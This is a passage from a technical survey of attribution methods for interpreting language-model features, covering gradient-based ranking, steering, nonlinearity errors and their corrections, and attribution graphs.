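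Attribution was also more accurate when Guo and colleagues used each prompt's own gradient instead of the average gradient of similar prompts. For 17 to 52 percent of the selected features, depending on the model, the part of the attribution that comes from activation and gradient varying together was larger than the part that comes from their averages. Multiplying a feature's average activation by an average gradient therefore isn't a reliable way to estimate its attribution.

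### How far the linear estimate reaches

Guo and colleagues also steered by larger amounts, scaled to the highest activation each feature reached on the evaluation prompts. They counted the estimate as failed when it differed from the measured response by more than half the estimate's size.

At a step of one maximum activation, the estimate broke down for 4 to 24 percent of the features FDFI had selected, depending on the model, and had the right sign for about 95 percent or more. At five times the maximum, it broke down for 65 to 74 percent. Among the features with the largest probe coefficients, it broke down for 7 to 15 percent at one maximum and 39 to 60 percent at five. Even at the largest step, the slope was closer to the measured response than the probe coefficient was in at least 95 percent of cases.

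The limit is probably tighter in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues measured the response by steering in both directions and taking half the difference, which cancels any curvature that shifts the target the same way in both directions. When someone steers in only one direction, that curvature has its full effect.

### Choosing sets of features

To test whether attribution would lead a researcher to different features, Guo and colleagues compared several selection rules on the 28 combinations of model and task that had enough FDFI features. For each combination, they used each rule to select up to ten features. They then ablated each set on prompts that attribution and the simpler rules had not used for selection. The comparison was post hoc, since they specified it after seeing their overall results, though before running it.

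| Rule that attribution was compared with | Average advantage of attribution | Cases where attribution had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference between class means | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

The advantage is the difference in the size of the average ablation effect, measured in standard deviations of the log-probability. Most of this advantage comes from Gemma-2-9B, where the effects were several times larger than in the other models.

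The data don't establish that attribution selects better sets than FDFI, even though FDFI never uses a gradient. On Gemma-2-2B, FDFI's sets had larger effects than attribution's, by 0.21 on average. When Guo and colleagues allowed for chance in which tasks they included, the 95 percent interval for attribution's overall advantage ran from −0.18 to 1.44. Attribution's advantage over the difference between class means is also uncertain, because it isn't significant after correction for five comparisons.

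The design also favours attribution, because attribution's sets maximise the size of the summed first-order effect and so contain features that push the answer in the same direction. The other rules rank features by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, and may combine features that raise the answer's probability with others that lower it. Removing both kinds together can have little effect even if each feature matters. A fairer test would let every rule select features of one sign, or ablate the selected features one at a time.

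### Features that caused an answer

These comparisons leave out the simplest rule, which is to take the most active features. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests that rule against a method called GradSAE. GradSAE ranks features by activation times gradient, averaged over the prompt's tokens. This is attribution with a zero baseline, not the gradient alone as the name might suggest. The comparison method averages the activations without the gradient.

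They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and kept only questions that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B answered correctly. They then ablated the top features under each ranking and counted how many answers still matched exactly. These are the results for an SAE at layer 9:

| Features ablated | Still correct, ranked by activation | Still correct, ranked by attribution |
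|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The gap was wider in later layers. At layer 31, ablating the highest-scoring features, about half as many as are active on a typical token, left 69.5 percent of answers correct when features were ranked by activation and 6.5 percent when they were ranked by attribution. Attribution also did better on a Llama 3 model. Ablating the lowest-scoring features did almost no harm under either ranking.

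The two rankings selected largely different features. Only 18 percent of the top features by activation were also among the top features by attribution. This fits the Claude 3 Sonnet example, where the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation. The activation ranking also depended much less on the question. When two questions were about the same passage, their top features overlapped by about 90 percent under activation and about 50 percent under attribution. The passage makes up most of the prompt, so it largely determines which features are active, but the answer depends on only some of them.

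Activation times gradient is therefore the better rule for explaining an answer that a model has already given. A feature that is inactive on the prompt can't have contributed to the answer by being present, but the gradient alone would still give it a high score if the model would respond strongly to it.

### Features that could cause an answer

The gradient alone can be more useful than attribution for predicting the effect of steering, because steering can turn on a feature that wasn't active. Suppose feature A has an activation of 10 and the target has a slope of 0.2 along its direction, while feature B has an activation of 0.1 and a slope of 5. Feature A has the larger attribution, 2 compared with 0.5, and explains more of the output. But adding one unit of feature B's direction should raise the target by 5, compared with 0.2 for feature A. If feature B's activation were zero, its attribution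 with a zero baseline would also be zero, even if its slope were still 5.

Shu and colleagues' steering experiment shows that features that explain one answer may transfer poorly to another question. They removed the top features for one question and inserted those from a second question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the second question instead. With ten features, the model gave the exact answer to the second question in only 8.0 percent of cases when the features were chosen by attribution, and 4.6 percent when they were chosen by activation.

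Among these studies, only Guo and colleagues directly tested ranking by the gradient alone. They took 28 lists of features that FDFI had already selected and tried to pick the feature in each list with the largest steering response per unit. At a step of one standard deviation, ranking by gradient found that feature in all 28 lists. FDFI's own statistic found it in four and the probe coefficient in two, compared with about three expected by chance. Ranking by gradient found it in 16 lists at a step of one maximum activation, and in five at a step of five times the maximum. The analysis was post hoc and used the same prompts to calculate the gradients and measure the responses. It also didn't compare the gradient alone with activation times gradient.

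Steering in practice often takes much larger steps. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore run the model with the feature switched on instead of using a gradient. They compute two scores for each feature, both based on the top 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for it. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," raise the feature by ten times the activation of the prompt's most active feature, and measure how probable the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens becomes. A step this large is well outside the range where Guo and colleagues found the slope reliable.

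Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma-2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third had higher output scores. One layer-8 feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a layer-22 feature that has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero made the model write naturally about a girl's hair.

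Arad and colleagues tested the output score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average steering score of Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They also report a nearly threefold improvement, but that is relative to the lower scores in the original AxBench paper. Prompting the model scored about 1.07 in that paper, roughly twice the best filtered result.

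Later results are less favourable to this score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token gave better steering in three models. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to filter features based on descriptions of both their inputs and their effects. On 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B, this filter did 30.5 percent better than the output score and 23.2 percent better than no filter, across different shares of features kept. These figures imply that filtering by output score did slightly worse than not filtering.

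A gradient computed on one prompt may also be a poor guide to a feature's effect on another. Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that few features have a consistent effect that acts like a reusable direction, and that the effect of steering can vary across prompts or go against the intended direction. For steering, the gradient alone is therefore best used to shortlist features, after averaging it over the kinds of prompts to be steered. It takes far less compute than the output score, which requires a forward pass for each feature. The shortlisted features still need testing at the intended strength, because the gradient's ranking becomes unreliable as the steps grow.

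Gradients can also influence which features an SAE learns. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active on each token, chosen partly by activation times the size of the gradient of the model's prediction loss. In GPT-2 small, steering with these features added, on average, more than five times as much probability to the tokens their directions pointed to as steering with features from a standard SAE of the same type did. The strongest features in the two dictionaries had about equally large effects. The average differed mainly because the gradient-trained dictionary had fewer features with no effect on those tokens.

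## When the linear estimate misses the real effect

Attribution assumes that the target's slope stays constant as a feature moves to its baseline value. In the tests described so far, some scores were much too small or too large. This can happen because the slope changes along the way, because large opposing influences nearly cancel and leave a small slope, or because one feature's effect depends on another feature.

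### Saturation

Let the target be the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Suppose one feature contributes 8 to z and everything else contributes −2, so z = 6 and the target is σ(6) = 0.9975. Ablating the feature reduces z to −2 and the target to 0.1192, a fall of 0.878.

The slope of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.00247 at z = 6. Multiplying by 8 gives an attribution of 0.020, about 2 percent of the real effect. The attribution is this small because the feature has pushed the target so far into the sigmoid's flat region that a slightly smaller activation would barely change the target.

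Integrated gradients largely fixes this. With ten equal steps and the slope taken at the midpoint of each, the average slope is 0.1101 and the estimate is 0.881. Venhoff and colleagues use a version that needs less compute because it averages only the gradients at the two ends. In this example, it gives 0.430, about half the real effect. They cite earlier evidence that this version does about as well as integrated gradients when the two prompts differ only in a small, specific way.

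Curvature can also make a score too large. If z were 0 and the feature still contributed 8 to it, the slope would be 0.25 and the attribution would be 2, but the target could fall by at most 0.5.

If the target were z itself, the attribution would be exactly 8. But changing the target doesn't remove flat regions inside the model, and attention is the clearest case. An attention head scores each token it can read by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that the softmax reduces to a sigmoid when only one key varies.

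The numbers above therefore apply to attention too. Suppose z is now one token's lead in score over all the others. The lead is 6, and a feature contributes 8 to it, so without the feature it would be −2. The head gives that token a weight of 0.9975. Without the feature, the weight would be 0.1192, and the head would take most of its information from other tokens. The gradient predicts a change of only 0.020. A feature that determines which token the head attends to can thus get an attribution score close to zero when the attention is most concentrated.

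Kramár and colleagues found that many of the components that attribution ranked far too low in Pythia-12B were keys and queries, and that patching them changed the attention weights considerably.

### Cancellation

A feature can affect the target by several paths, and the gradient adds up their effects. When these effects nearly cancel, a modest error on one path can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a feature raises the target by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a real effect of 1. If the linear estimate of the second path is 10 percent too large, that path counts as −9.9 and the total is 0.1, which is ten times too small. A slightly larger error would reverse the sign of the total.

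Kramár and colleagues looked for cancellation by comparing each neuron's direct effect on the output with its total effect. They examined three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects the linear estimate badly underestimated on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so other paths must have offset most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation was between indirect paths.

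Opposing influences also appear in grammar. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes two kinds of neuron in Pythia-1B that affect the choice of verb form. One kind promotes the correct form, and the other appears to oppose agreement. A feature for plural subjects that fed into both kinds would have paths of opposite sign.

Sometimes a feature's effects along different paths do cancel. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recounts a philosophical example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, which causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. A feature in the boulder's position has a total effect of zero, so a score of zero is correct. Someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer may still want to see that feature.

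### Interaction and missed causes

Suppose two features each have an activation of 1. The table compares a target that needs either feature with one that needs both:

| Target | Attribution of each | Effect of ablating one | Effect of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, f₁ + f₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f₁ · f₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the features add up to 2, but the target stops rising at 1. Removing one feature leaves the target unchanged, and removing both takes it to zero. In the second row, removing either feature eliminates the whole effect, so each score is correct individually, but the scores sum to 2 while the total effect is 1. The California and capitals features in the Claude 3 Sonnet example may work this way.

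Exact ablation also gives zero in the first row, so a more accurate estimate can't fix the error. Mueller traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation behind most interpretability experiments. On this view, one event depends on another if the first wouldn't have happened without the second. When two causes are each sufficient, the outcome would still have happened if only one were missing, so by this test it depends on neither. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Ablating single features applies the same test, so methods that estimate single ablations, including integrated gradients, relevance propagation and second-order terms, can at best approximate the same wrong result more closely.

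The redundancy may appear only when a component is patched. Kramár and colleagues note that later components may change their behaviour to compensate for patching an earlier one. A feature may therefore have been responsible for the output on the original prompt and still show little effect when removed.

Integrated gradients can avoid the zero if it moves both features together. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope of min(1, f₁ + f₂) is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each feature scores 0.5. The product f₁ · f₂ also gives each feature 0.5 along this path. The scores sum correctly in both cases but don't show whether one feature is enough or both are needed. Distinguishing the two rows requires both single and joint ablations.

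### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, has one correction for saturated attention and another for cancellation. The attention correction computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after it. For each key or query, it calculates the attention weights that the patched value would produce, then multiplies the change in the weights by the target's gradient with respect to them. In the attention example, it would use the true change of 0.878 instead of the linear estimate of 0.020. Correcting all keys and queries together takes less compute than two forward passes.

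The other correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute scores. Suppose the feature with paths of 10 and −9 belongs to one layer of a 12-layer model, and the negative path runs through a single later layer. Blocking that later layer gives a score of 10, blocking the feature's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1, for a sum of 11. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 rather than 12, because a component always scores zero when its own layer is blocked. The result is 1, which matches the real effect only by coincidence, but the feature's score is no longer close to zero.

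GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. It also discards the sign of the effect.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution beat the alternatives that didn't use gradients, and AtP* left fewer important components late in the ranking. Plain attribution ranked only a small minority of them too low, so AtP*'s advantage matters most to someone who wants to find every important component. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They recommend AtP* for single pairs of prompts, the attention correction alone for attention components over many prompts, and plain attribution for neurons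 over many prompts.

The paper's experiments cover attention components and MLP neurons. It discusses SAE features but does not test them. The attention correction would be harder to apply to a feature in the residual stream, because a single feature can change the keys and queries of every later head. Each active feature would therefore need its own set of recalculated attention weights.

### Relevance propagation

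RelP, the method that let neuron circuits match feature circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, replaces some of the local slopes in the backward pass with coefficients that keep the total contribution roughly constant from layer to layer. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) took the rules for these replacements from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs.

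One RelP rule applies to activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. GELU's output is lowest near x = −0.75, where it is −0.17 and the slope is zero. An ordinary gradient therefore predicts no change, although setting x to zero would raise the output by 0.17. RelP holds the factor at its current value of 0.227 and predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17, which is exact. If x moves only part of the way to zero, RelP predicts a proportional share of that rise, which may be wrong.

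RelP has another rule for normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size before passing it to a layer. Just before the final normalisation, doubling the whole vector has almost no effect on the logits. With a zero baseline, the attributions of the features, the bias and the error term must therefore sum to almost zero, however much each one matters. RelP treats the divisor as a constant, so the scores sum to the logit difference, apart from any fixed bias added later.

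Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and plain attribution with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary. The table gives the correlation with the real effects for plain attribution, followed by RelP:

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.461 → 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.728 → 0.898 | 0.981 → 0.986 |
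| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 |

The gains were generally smaller for attention outputs, and RelP was still only moderately accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested. This version of RelP had no special rule for attention, so saturated softmax slopes remained. The version that Arora and colleagues used holds the attention weights constant, which cuts the path through the softmax, so a feature that only determines where a head attends gets no attribution for it. Neither version would recover the 0.878 in the attention example.

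Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on SAE features, using the Pythia-70M dictionaries and three of the four agreement structures. It found circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, with a tenth as many backward passes. They didn't compare the scores of individual features with exact ablations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gain for SAE features was slight or absent, as described earlier. This may be because ablating a feature is usually a much smaller edit than patching a layer's whole output, so there is less curvature to correct.

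### Second-order terms

*When Attribution Patching Lies* keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The correction needs only the product Hδ, not the full matrix, which would be enormous. A second backward pass computes this product by differentiating the scalar g·δ.

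In the sigmoid example, the extra term adds 0.079 to the estimated fall of 0.020. The new estimate, 0.098, is still far below the actual fall of 0.878, because the slope and curvature at z = 6 give little information about the steep region at lower z. The paper's multi-step version splits the move into smaller parts and corrects the estimate for each one. With five parts, it estimates a fall of 0.920 and uses about as many backward passes as ten-point integrated gradients.

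The paper measures error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. These are some of the results for attention heads and other components:

| Model and task | Attribution | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary sentences | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary sentences | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
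| Pythia-410M, John and Mary sentences | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In Pythia-410M, the edits were so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Factual recall hardly improved at all.

Compute is a more basic problem, because each feature has its own direction and the correction needs at least one more backward pass for each. Exact ablation of a feature takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, so the correction is hard to justify for features that one could ablate instead. The same applies to integrated gradients when each feature is varied separately.

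The second-order term can also help identify unreliable estimates. The paper divides the size of this term by the size of the attribution to get a reliability score, and a high value means that curvature could change the estimate substantially. In the sigmoid example, the score is 4. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of components, including 89 percent of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, the score flagged an attention head that ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by attribution, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

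The correction treats components one at a time, so it omits the terms for interactions between them. For f₁ · f₂, the curvature along each feature is zero, so the two scores still sum to 2. For min(1, f₁ + f₂), the slope and curvature are both zero, so both scores stay at zero.

The main tests of this method used attention heads, neurons and MLP outputs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* mentions gains for SAE features in an appendix but lists scaling the correction to them as future work. The SAE encoder's nonlinearity also adds curvature that the paper doesn't measure. Integrated gradients and RelP have stronger evidence on SAE features, though most of it comes from one small model.

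### Checking the shortlist and the features below it

None of these corrections fixes every kind of error in the linear estimate, so a ranking still needs to be checked with real ablations. In the first section's example of a 100-token prompt with 30,000 active feature-token pairs, about 1,000 forward passes are enough for a useful check.

A researcher could start by ablating the 300 highest-scoring pairs one at a time, with the same target and baseline value as in the attribution. This replaces the estimates with measured effects and shows which scores were inflated. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* used RelP to choose candidate neurons for subject-verb agreement and, after narrowing the list, ended with 18 neurons and one attention head. These were nearly as necessary and sufficient for the behaviour as a set with about 6,000 times as many neurons, although the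 paper doesn't claim that the circuit is the smallest or best possible.

The next step is to ablate the confirmed features together and compare the result with the sum of their individual effects. A larger joint effect suggests that some features can substitute for each other, as in min(1, f₁ + f₂). A smaller one suggests that they depend on each other, as in f₁ · f₂. Both patterns can occur in the same group and offset each other, so it helps to test pairs as well (190 pairs for the top 20 features).

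A large joint effect doesn't prove that the group is complete. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output the other way. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction of the final activation moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire activation. If a group of features has a larger effect than the whole layer, the shortlist is probably missing features that push the other way, as with Hanna and Mueller's circuit whose faithfulness was far above 1.

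The researcher should then test features that scored low. Suppose 300 of them, chosen at random, all have effects below some threshold when ablated singly. The 95 percent upper limit on the share above the threshold is then about 1 percent, so almost 300 of the remaining 29,700 pairs could still exceed it, about as many as were on the original shortlist. A random sample can therefore show that misses are uncommon, but it can't rule them out. Saturated features are likely to be strongly active, so the researcher should sample very active features with low scores more heavily and report their results separately.

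Ablating features one at a time will still miss redundant pairs, so finding them requires ablating features in groups. If each low-scoring feature has a one-in-two chance of being in a group, a quarter of groups will contain both members of a given pair on average, and ten groups have a 94 percent chance of including both together at least once. But removing half of these features may push the activation far outside its normal range. Giving each feature a one-in-ten chance makes the edit much milder, but only one group in a hundred will then contain both members. About 200 groups of this size would use up the rest of the budget and include most pairs at least once.

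Kramár and colleagues use random groups more formally. They patch many random subsets of components and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average of those that don't. From this comparison, they calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component the shortlist missed. Each run tests many components. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so a low limit isn't strong evidence against redundancy.

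Exact measurements of some features can also improve the scores of the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, draw a small sample of components evenly from eight score levels, patch each one and find the median error of the estimates. They add this median to every unmeasured score and use their remaining measurements to patch the components with the largest scores. With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26 percent lower than when they patched only the top components for the same running time.

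The sample has to represent the whole range of scores. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the top-scoring components instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings. The correction also did little to improve the ranking, since both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding the same amount to every score keeps the unmeasured components in the same order, though it can change which scores are largest in absolute value. Zhang and colleagues tested neurons and attention heads, and they suggest sparse features as a next step.

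## Following a target back through several layers of features

A ranking lists the features that affected the target, but it doesn't show how they affected each other. In the agreement task, the ranking might include an early feature that fires on plural nouns and a late one that promotes plural verbs. The early feature may have affected the output through the late one or by another route. To find out, researchers also take gradients from one feature to another.

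### Edge scores

Marks and colleagues call a connection between two nodes an edge. Its score estimates how much the earlier node affects the target by way of the later one. For an earlier feature i and a later feature j that it affects directly, the score is

edge score = ∂m/∂fⱼ × ∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ × (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)

This is the predicted change in the target if feature j took the value it would have with feature i at its baseline, and everything else that feature i affects directly stayed the same. Suppose feature i has an activation of 2 and a baseline of 0, feature j rises by 0.5 for each unit of feature i, and the target rises by 3 for each unit of feature j. The score is 3 × 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −3, so resetting feature i to its baseline should lower the target by 3 through this edge.

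The middle factor comes from the weights of the two SAEs and the part of the model between them. For a feature j that is active, it is

∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ = eⱼ · Jvᵢ

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. Multiplying it by the decoder direction vᵢ gives the shift in the later activation when feature i rises by one unit. The dot product of that shift with eⱼ, the encoder's weight vector for feature j, gives the change in feature j's input. If feature j is inactive, the derivative of its output is zero and the edge disappears.

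Edges between residual streams in neighbouring layers need a correction. A feature in the layer-3 residual stream can affect one in the layer-4 residual stream directly, because the stream carries the vector forward, or indirectly, through layer 4's attention and MLP. The ordinary derivative includes all these routes, but the indirect ones already have their own edges. Marks and colleagues therefore subtract the product of derivatives along each indirect route. If the full derivative is 0.9 and the route through an MLP feature contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the direct edge is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

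They then keep the edges whose absolute scores exceed a threshold. The two routes from subject to verb in the relative-clause circuit come from these edges. That circuit's faithfulness score doesn't test the edges, though, because it depends only on which nodes the circuit contains.

### Attribution graphs and what they freeze

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) changed the model to make the effects between features linear. They replaced the MLPs, whose neurons respond nonlinearly, with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing one vector. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model, with up to 10 million features,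 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million.

Simply swapping the features in for the MLPs gives what they call the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. (They included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.) This is too loose a match for studying one output, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt, with three adjustments:

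- Each attention head keeps the attention pattern it had in the original model on that prompt.
- Each normalisation step divides by the same number as it did in the original.
- A constant error term at each layer and token makes up whatever the transcoder features miss.

With these adjustments, every activation and logit matches the original exactly.

The effects are linear because the signal from one feature's decoder to another's encoder passes only through fixed linear maps. With its pattern fixed, an attention head outputs a weighted sum of linear functions of the tokens' vectors. Normalisation becomes division by a constant, and the residual stream only adds. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's JumpReLU function, which sets the encoder's output, called the preactivation, to zero if it is below the feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

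An edge in the resulting attribution graph is the earlier feature's activation times its weight on the later feature:

Aᵢⱼ = fᵢ × (eⱼ · Jvᵢ)

For a cross-layer feature, the term in brackets is a sum over the layers it writes to before feature j. J is now the Jacobian with the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs held constant, so it contains only direct routes and nothing needs to be subtracted. The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation. For example, edges of 4, 1.5 and −0.5 give a preactivation of 5.

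These edges measure a contribution to the next feature, whereas those of Marks and colleagues measure a contribution to the target. To connect a distant feature to the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and multiply along each path. If one feature supplies 60 percent of a logit's input and another supplies 30 percent of that feature's input, the path has a strength of 0.18. Writing A for the matrix of rescaled edges, the total over all paths is

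A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning the graph using these totals typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. Because the totals use absolute values, two paths with opposite effects both count as influence. The totals are therefore suitable for choosing what to look at, but not for predicting the direction of an effect.

One example uses the Michael Jordan sentence from Anthropic's earlier single-layer trial. Its graph has two main paths. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for sports in general, which promote "basketball", "football" and other sports. "Michael Jordan" activates features about basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". The earlier trial could find only the second path because it subtracted the "golf" logit. Suppressing either path's first group of features in the model had a large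 effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other path's first group, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

### Exact on one prompt only

A local replacement model can match every activation of the original model and still compute them differently. Suppose the original computes x² and the replacement computes 3x. At x = 3, both give 9. If we lower x to 2, the original gives 4 and the replacement gives 6. The replacement has in effect frozen one of the two factors in x × x at 3. An attribution graph similarly freezes attention patterns, even when a pattern depends on the same features whose information it carries.

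Freezing the attention patterns also hides features that only affect where a head attends, as it does in one version of RelP. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a path to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where heads attend.

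They tested how far the two models diverge by making the same small changes to both. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew over further layers. The direction of the change stayed fairly accurate, but its size could be badly wrong, more so with larger dictionaries. They suspect this happens because the normalisation denominators are frozen and can no longer shrink a vector that has become too long.

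The influence totals were more reliable as a ranking. For pairs of features, they had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the later feature when the earlier one was ablated. In the case studies, however, Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed while changing features, so those experiments couldn't detect effects that occur through changes in attention.

### A replication in GPT-2 small

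In a LessWrong post, David reports trying to explain ordinary next-token predictions with the method of Marks and colleagues. His team applied it to GPT-2 small one prompt at a time, with the log-loss of the next token as the target and a baseline of zero. They kept the features with the largest scores at each stage of the model, computed the edges between them and corrected for double counting. The correction is harder in GPT-2 than in Pythia. Pythia's attention and MLP run in parallel within a layer, but GPT-2's MLP also takes the attention output as input, so some routes pass through both. Applying the Pythia formula unchanged would subtract those routes twice.

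They first looked at the top-scoring feature for each of five prompts. David argues that if the feature closest to the output doesn't explain the prediction, the graph behind it can't either.

| Prompt | Model's top token | Tokens promoted by the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) | Closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | Surnames of various Michaels |
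| Make America Great | Again | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | Code |

David counts only the first and fourth as correct, though a feature for surnames of people named Michael at least partly explains "Jordan". The edges were less informative. For the parenthesis feature and the "question" feature, the team looked up the strongest incoming edge from each earlier stage. In both cases, two of the three edges came from features the team couldn't interpret, and the third came from a feature for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features appeared for both prompts, although the prompts have little in common.

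David blames the SAEs. Each one approximates the model at a single point, and he thinks such local approximations can't be combined into a full explanation. He contrasts them with cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In their graph, one set of features computes the last digit while another estimates the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, getting the last digit wrong but the tens digit right.

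When each layer has its own transcoder, one concept often appears as a chain of near-identical features, and if the dictionary lacks one of them, the trace stops there. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder merged into layer 1. But the merged graph may be easier to read partly because it is less accurate. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph can't show.

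The GPT-2 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary type, because it also lacked the paired prompts of the agreement study. Without them, features that help with almost any prediction stayed in the ranking. This would explain why the same features appeared for both a closing parenthesis and "question". Repeating the experiment with contrasting prompts and the same SAEs would show how much of the problem comes from the dictionaries.

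### Features that switch on or off

Both kinds of graph also assume that an intervention doesn't change which features are active. *circuit-tracer*, a public tool for making attribution graphs, computes effects only for features that are active on the prompt. An inactive feature has no node, so the graph can't predict that it will switch on. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested how often this matters.

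Li mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on every token. The encoder computes a preactivation for every feature, keeps the k largest positive ones and sets the rest to zero. In the main test, on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, k is 16 and each dictionary has 32,768 features. A feature's margin is the distance its preactivation would have to move, with all others fixed, before it entered or left the selection. If pⱼ is the preactivation of feature j, and θₖ and θₖ₊₁ are the kth and (k+1)th largest preactivations, then

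margin = pⱼ − max(θₖ₊₁, 0) if feature j is selected
margin = pⱼ − max(θₖ, 0) if it isn't

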